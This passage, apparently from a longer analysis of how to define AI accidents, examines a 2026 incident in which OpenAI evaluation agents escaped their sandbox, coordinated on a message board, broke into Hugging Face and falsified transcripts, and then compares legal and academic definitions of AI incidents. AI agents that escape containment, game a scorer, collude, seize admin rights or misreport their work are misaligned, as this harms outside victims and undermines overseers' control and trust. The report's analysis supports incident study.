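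Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 still managed to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

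Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included programs that an agent can't exploit in the way the task requires. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

To pass, an agent had to bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into the target program. Within hours, agents could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

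The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so the attack did not even help them cheat. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive: the agents were looking for solutions online. The two accounts partly agree. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation lists finding solutions among the agents' reasons for joining, but puts learning about the scorer first.

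The investigation contradicts some early reporting. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack while recognising, in their written reasoning, that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right, and Greenblatt likewise found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

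The evidence about motives is good by the standards of AI incidents, though far from perfect. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also practised falsifying their own transcripts. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small-scale.

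### Harm and departure

The break-in clearly meets the harm condition. Hugging Face lost control of part of its systems, and the agents took private data from the company and its users.

It also departed from what OpenAI wanted, which was to learn whether a model could attack a particular program inside a sandbox. No one has suggested that OpenAI secretly wanted an attack on another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some agents even abandoned their tasks, deliberately ending their runs to give the other agents information about the scorer and accepting that they would probably fail. This makes it hard to see the whole episode as excessive zeal for an assignment.

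OpenAI's training had rewarded similar conduct on a smaller scale. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social-media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and was rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. So well before the July test, conduct that the intended specification ruled out was earning rewards under the written one.

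### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Nobody at OpenAI predicted this particular attack, and the company learned of its role a week after the attack ended. The dates in its report largely settle whether it had anticipated this kind of event. The agents reached one another and the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed at the time |
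|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent tried to get online through the internal service, and failed | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on the service | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| By 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator control of the service | On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
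| 4–5 July | Their activity made the service crash | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down |
| 8 July | After testing resumed on 7 July, agents got online again and built a new message board | No alert that led to the agents until 19 July |

By 5 July at the latest, staff knew that agents in this evaluation would break through their isolation and take over an internal system. That description was narrow enough for OpenAI to act on. Before testing resumed, the company blocked the weaknesses it had found and restricted what agents could ask of the service. If we define the kind of event as "test agents escape from their sandbox", OpenAI had anticipated it.

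If the kind of event is described as hundreds of test agents cooperating to attack another company, the documents don't show that anybody had anticipated it. In May, agents used Hugging Face credentials whose owners had left them exposed online, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed before the July investigation. One of the METR investigators titled a personal account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A specialist's surprise is good evidence that the field did not expect such an attack, but weaker evidence about people inside OpenAI, who had seen the alerts.

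Those people did not all know the same things. The responders of 27 June had found the message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders of its incident response did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant. As with *Challenger*, the answer depends on whose knowledge counts as the organisation's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

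OpenAI also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own findings make it hard to accept that this combination was rare. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

On the legal scale, OpenAI plainly did not intend the attack or accept it as a known side effect. Recklessness would require that somebody recognised a real chance of the agents harming outsiders and went ahead anyway. The repairs of 5 and 6 July count against that, because they suggest the staff thought they had dealt with the danger. Negligence is harder to rule out. It depends on what a reasonable developer would have done after finding that its agents had taken over a system, and two days is a short time to find out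 why they had done it.

### The case for calling it an accident

The simplest reason to call the break-in an accident is that no person meant it to happen. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, apparently saw no conflict in calling the attack accidental, although attacks are normally intended. OpenAI likewise called the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Sienicki and Sienicki also use "accidental" to mean unintended.

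Leveson's definition leads to the same answer, provided that "unplanned" means unplanned by the people responsible for the system. The agents themselves planned a good deal. One sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often divided the work further. Leveson had little need to specify whose plans counted in 1995, because software did not organise its own projects then.

Calling such harm an accident keeps attention on the people who could have prevented it. Krueger complained in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" lets developers off too lightly. But describing the break-in as something the agents decided to do could let OpenAI off even more lightly, by making it look like another victim of the agents, even though it had trained them, removed their safeguards and restarted the test.

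### The case against

The opposing argument is based on how the harm came about. Suppose a salesman breaks into a client's office to find out how the client scores bids. His firm never wanted him to do this, but nobody would call the burglary an accident, because he chose to do it.

The comparison with the salesman can hold even if an AI agent, unlike a person, has no intentions. An agent that meets an obstacle can try something else, whereas a worn valve keeps failing in the same way until somebody replaces it. OpenAI closed the known gaps on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, but according to its own log, agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight on 8 July.

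Agents that share their discoveries make this worse. In a simple model, three barriers separate a test from the outside world, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting past any one of them. An agent working alone gets past all three one time in a million, so the chance that any of 700 isolated agents escapes is about 0.07%. Now suppose the first agent past each barrier tells the rest how. The chance that at least one of the 700 gets past a given barrier is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%, and the chance that all three barriers fall is about 99.7%.

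The model overstates the effect of having many agents because it treats their attempts as independent. Agents that run on the same AI model will tend to try the same things, so 700 of them amount to fewer than 700 separate attempts. Still, the agents at OpenAI shared their methods. Greenblatt reports that one agent designed a way to extract files from Hugging Face, and that hundreds were using it within hours. An engineer who calculates the safety of three barriers as if they faced only random faults will greatly overestimate it.

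On this argument, chosen acts need their own remedies. OpenAI's plan consists of containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Stronger containment and a quicker response would also help with accidents that involve no choice, such as a burst pipe. But reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, training it to stay within limits, and giving it better instructions make sense only if the system selects its actions. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI ran its test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

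Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt that better security alone can prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree. According to CyberScoop's summary (2026), it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

These are good reasons to distinguish chosen acts from slips, but they don't show that chosen acts aren't accidents. Crashes caused by worn brakes and by sleepy drivers also call for different remedies, yet people call both accidents. Some of the remedies at OpenAI would also have been ordinary. Someone could have taken out the tasks that no model had solved, which would have removed most of what the agents were talking about. The salesman's burglary is no accident because a person intended it, whereas no person intended what happened at OpenAI.

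The stronger practical worry is that calling such behaviour an accident could lead to the wrong people dealing with it. On 27 June, responders to a security alert worked out what the agents were doing and let the test continue. OpenAI now writes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is adding a procedure for misalignment that will specify what staff must escalate, which specialists must take part and who can stop a test.

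### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that it had misconfigured. Human error played a larger part there than at OpenAI, and such error can affect whether an attack counts as a mistake. Suppose a company tells an agent that every machine it can reach belongs to a hacking exercise, but a setup error leaves the agent connected to the internet. If the agent attacks a stranger's server, it chooses the attack as deliberately as the agents at OpenAI did. But it has no reason to think the attack is out of bounds, so the attack is a mistake by Google DeepMind's test.

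Checking the network connection would have protected the stranger, but training that agent to respect the limits of its task would not have, because people had described those limits wrongly. Agents at OpenAI had recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, so stating the task more clearly might have changed little unless it also gave them a reason to stop.

The two companies' incidents may share a structural cause. Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computers, and both failed to keep the attacks inside the test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask whether a single person, by being more careful, could have changed the outcome. At OpenAI, somebody could have stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until the company understood the message board. But when two leading developers have similar failures within months of each other, individual carelessness is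 a less satisfying explanation.

Competition is an obvious possible cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it often causes harm indirectly, by affecting how thoroughly companies evaluate their systems, what safety margins they keep and when they deploy. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July could be an example, but the company does not explain in its report why it resumed so soon. It says only that its earlier controls had balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

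## What do laws, incident databases and researchers use instead?

Whether OpenAI had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face depends on how broadly one describes the event and whose knowledge counts. Officials who write reporting rules mostly avoid both questions by defining events by their outcomes.

Aviation provides an older model in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. An occurrence during the operation of an aircraft is an accident if somebody dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or if it goes missing. The definition does not depend on what the manufacturer intended or what the airline expected. Annex 13 classifies a near-collision as a "serious incident".

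The definition leaves out injuries that people on board inflict on themselves or each other, but investigators still apply it to deliberate destruction. When a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into a mountain in 2015, the French authorities published an accident report. This did not excuse him, because the only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents, and others decide who is to blame.

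### The OECD and the European Union

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems cause harm, directly or indirectly, through their "development, use or malfunction". Malfunction is therefore only one of three possible causes. "Use" includes misuse, whether or not the user meant any harm, and "development" covers harm that occurs before anyone uses the system, such as a breach of copyright in training. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities, the environment or even a company's reputation.

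The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and it counts near misses as hazards. Its use of "hazard" is broader than the one in system safety and includes elements of a system's design, training and operating context.

The OECD's experts compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They deliberated for over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the organisation's website. The result is not binding, and each country can decide which incidents and hazards to deal with.

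The EU's AI Act gives similar wording legal force. Under Article 3(49), as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that results, even indirectly, in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is partly circular, since it explains "serious incident" with the word "incident". But the phrase "incident or malfunctioning" means that a system can cause a serious incident without malfunctioning. The definition doesn't exclude misuse, but it does leave out near misses.

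DLA Piper complains that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance that September. According to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), the guidance clarifies "malfunction", "unexpected behavior" and "drop in accuracy". It therefore mentions surprise, although the Act's definition doesn't require it.

It is unclear whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents is in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says providers of high-risk systems must report them from 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, such as employment or critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 73* places the reporting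 duty in a separate chapter, on monitoring after a product reaches the market, so the duty may have formally begun before the rules that give it most of its content.

Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, which the draft guidance does not cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

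### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth can occur without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

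The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. For that kind of incident, the harm has to be foreseeable, which is almost the opposite of requiring it to be unanticipated.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition that focused more on warning signs. It defined a "safety incident" as either a disaster or an event that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of one. The qualifying events were a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

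| Term | Harm required? | Departure from a specification required? | Surprise required? | Misuse included? | Near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO: accident | Yes, or a missing aircraft | No | No | In part | No, they are incidents |
| OECD: AI incident | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, they are AI hazards |
| OECD: AI hazard | No, plausible harm is enough | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU: serious incident | Yes, or a breach of rights | No | No | Apparently | No |
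| California: critical safety incident | For three of the four kinds | Only for loss of control and deception | No | Yes | Only deception by a model |
| New York: safety incident (2025 text) | No | Only for some kinds | No | Yes | Yes |

### A triage model that works as specified

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and its specification requires it to recognise at least 95% of urgent cases. Of 1,000 urgent patients in a year, 100 need an interpreter. The model recognises only 87 of these 100 (87%), compared with 873 of the other 900 (97%). That makes 960 of 1,000, or 96%, so the model meets its specification. The developer had predicted the gap in its risk assessment and judged it acceptable.

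Thirteen urgent patients who needed an interpreter therefore wait too long. Twelve recover fully. One, who has sepsis, suffers permanent kidney damage.

| Definition | The kidney damage | The twelve delays |
|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated departure from the intended specification | No, because the developer expected this kind of harm and accepted it | No |
| ICAO's accident, if hospitals had an equivalent | Yes | No, but they could be incidents |
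| OECD's AI incident | Yes | Only if the delay was itself a harm or breached the patients' rights; otherwise they are AI hazards |
| EU's serious incident | Yes | Only if the unequal treatment breached EU rules on fundamental rights |
| California's critical safety incident | No, because the law covers only the most capable models and much larger harms | No |
| New York's safety incident (2025 text) | No, for the same reasons | No |

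The two state laws exclude the case because of its size and the type of model, so the developer's prediction makes no difference under them. Under the original definition, that prediction decides whether the case counts as an accident, at least if "unanticipated" applies to kinds of event, and the patient would probably find it hard to understand why.

Even under definitions that count the injury, it may be hard to identify. If the model had done as well for these 100 patients as for everyone else, it would still have missed three of them. About ten of the thirteen delays are therefore due to the gap in performance, but nobody can tell which ten. An inspector who studies only the patient with sepsis will find that the model missed one case, as its specification allowed. The inspector has to compare the groups to discover the problem.

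Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance for focusing on single systems and single occurrences. They give the example of the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. This could happen without any one algorithm malfunctioning. The OECD's phrase "series of events" fits such cases better, and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

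### Why regulators start from the outcome

A provider covered by the EU's reporting duty generally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. California also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Foresight and intent usually take longer to establish. For a week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. In the triage case, the kidney damage is in the patient's notes within days, but an investigator would need the developer's files to find the prediction.

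Requiring accidents to be unanticipated would also give developers a reason not to report. The triage company could use its risk assessment to show that it had expected the delays, and then argue that no accident had occurred.

Companies can also gain from claiming that an accident surprised them. Koopman and Widen describe a pedestrian whom another vehicle threw into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the person, and the taxi pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a car that has just hit someone shouldn't move until it has located that person. A regulator who defines accidents by outcome can require a report without first settling whether the accident was foreseeable.

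This approach has two drawbacks. It brings in a great many reports, especially under a definition as broad as the OECD's, which covers financial losses, damaged reputations and, under "hazard", anything that could plausibly cause such harm. A report of an outcome also reveals little about its cause. The same kidney damage could follow from a poor specification, a software fault, a nurse who ignored a warning or an attack on the hospital's computers.

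Aviation deals with the second drawback in two stages. The outcome determines whether there is an investigation, and an independent agency may then spend a year or more studying the causes. The AI Act's process resembles the first stage more closely than the second, because the Act requires providers to investigate their own systems.

### Coding for intent

People can add the missing information later by coding each database entry for its cause. Researchers did this for the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks that other authors have described. Its first version, from August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The coders classed about 35% as intentional, 37% as unintentional and the rest as unclear.

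The entries describe what might go wrong, so the even split doesn't show how often real harms are intentional. The coding rules also mix intention with expectation. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is an unexpected one. By that rule, the delays at the triage company would be intentional, although nobody there wanted them, while the same delays at a company that had never checked would be unintentional. The repository uses "unintentional" for "unexpected", much as Merton's successors used "unintended" for "unanticipated".

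In the unclear quarter, the coders couldn't tell whether anyone was supposed to have expected the risk, even though they were reading documents written to explain it. A news report of an actual incident will usually contain even less about what the developer knew, so a database built from such reports can probably record who was hurt much more reliably than what anyone foresaw.

### Koopman and Widen: meeting constraints

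Some researchers want to redefine "safety", which would change what counts as a safety failure. Koopman and Widen propose new definitions for automated vehicles. Regardless of who is to blame, they count any adverse outcome as a loss, including harm to people, animals, property or the environment, and "negative societal externalities". They consider a vehicle acceptably safe if its makers can show, with a structured argument and evidence, that it meets a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system.

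Koopman and Widen's definition of safety widens the harm condition, replaces the designer's intent with requirements from outside the company, and drops the requirement of surprise. Existing definitions often limit safety to a stated operating environment. Koopman and Widen remove that limit because a driverless car has to cope when a sudden storm takes it outside the conditions its designers planned for.

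Constraints can also rule out results that look good on average. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. A city with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would then have 50, including 40 pedestrians. That would violate a constraint that protects pedestrians. The triage model, despite its 96%, would likewise have violated a constraint on the gap between groups of patients.

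Koopman and Widen count patterns of loss as well as individual losses. For example, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with driverless taxis. Eleven of them, which might each look minor alone, happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district.

The main objection is that developers can't show they have met every constraint if some haven't been written yet. Koopman and Widen partly concede this. They think it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before deployment, and they mention requirements that may come from future court decisions. They propose continuing safety engineering throughout the vehicle's life, so that constraints can be added as problems appear. That is sensible, but it means a car can satisfy the definition when it causes a new kind of loss.

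### Habli: acceptable risk in context

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Like Dobbe, Habli treats safety as a property of the whole system in its context, including social conditions such as a staff shortage that makes a hospital rely on software.

Habli classifies unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and maliciously caused harm as a security event. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, the American military standard MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. Both definitions require unintended harm, but neither requires surprise or a departure from a specification.

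The patient's kidney damage is therefore an accident, even though the developer predicted it. Whether the triage model was safe is a separate question that depends on whether the risk was acceptable, and to whom. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help decide whether a risk is acceptable. The triage company accepted the risk on behalf of patients who had no say.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to sort by intent. It is an accident if only people's intentions count, but it could be a security event if the agents' plans count too.

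This definition depends largely on the word "unacceptable", for which Habli gives no threshold. The omission is deliberate, because Habli regards risk as partly a social construct, but two reasonable people could apply the definition to the triage model and reach opposite conclusions. The definition is even harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a hospital that adopts one usually lacks the access to the model and its training data that it would need to estimate the risk.

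### Harding and Kirk-Giannini: preventing harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a field of research rather than a property of systems. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Of the three conditions, this definition keeps only harm. The harm need not be unintended, so research on misuse belongs to the field as fully as research on accidents.

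They cite Amodei and colleagues' definition as an example of something like their own view, although it leaves out harms that somebody intends.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions of AI safety by whether they explain what the field's central projects have in common and whether adopting them would help reduce harm. They reject a definition restricted to catastrophes from future systems, partly because small and large harms can have the same source. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also reject treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and they think traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harm from autonomous AI agents.

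Some people worry that such a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first if it reduced harm the most, but would no longer get priority automatically. They suspect it wouldn't come first.

Their argument that the broad definition reduces harm is weaker than it looks. They compare a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each will prevent with communities that do the same under a restriction. The unrestricted community will do at least as well almost by definition, if it can estimate how much harm projects will prevent. But real funders can't estimate this well, and a specialised field may build up skills that a general one wouldn't.

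The most common objection is to this breadth. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare "safety" with "bullying", which psychologists once used for repeated, intentional aggression among children and later extended to milder acts and to adults at work. In engineering, "safety" mainly concerned harm to health, property and the environment, but in AI it now also covers systemic injustice, human extinction and low mood. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also taking charge of discrimination and layoffs.

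Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether broadening the notion of safety is good or bad. A broader notion can lead developers to look for harms they used to ignore and state which ones they have dealt with. But Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that their definition excludes some things, including research on whether a government's use of AI is legitimate, or on how AI could help people flourish. That answers the charge that the definition is trivial, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which harms to investigate first.

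Each side also says the other's definition could help companies mislead people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite concern, that "safety" has come to include so much that a company could present a general improvement in its models as a safety advance.
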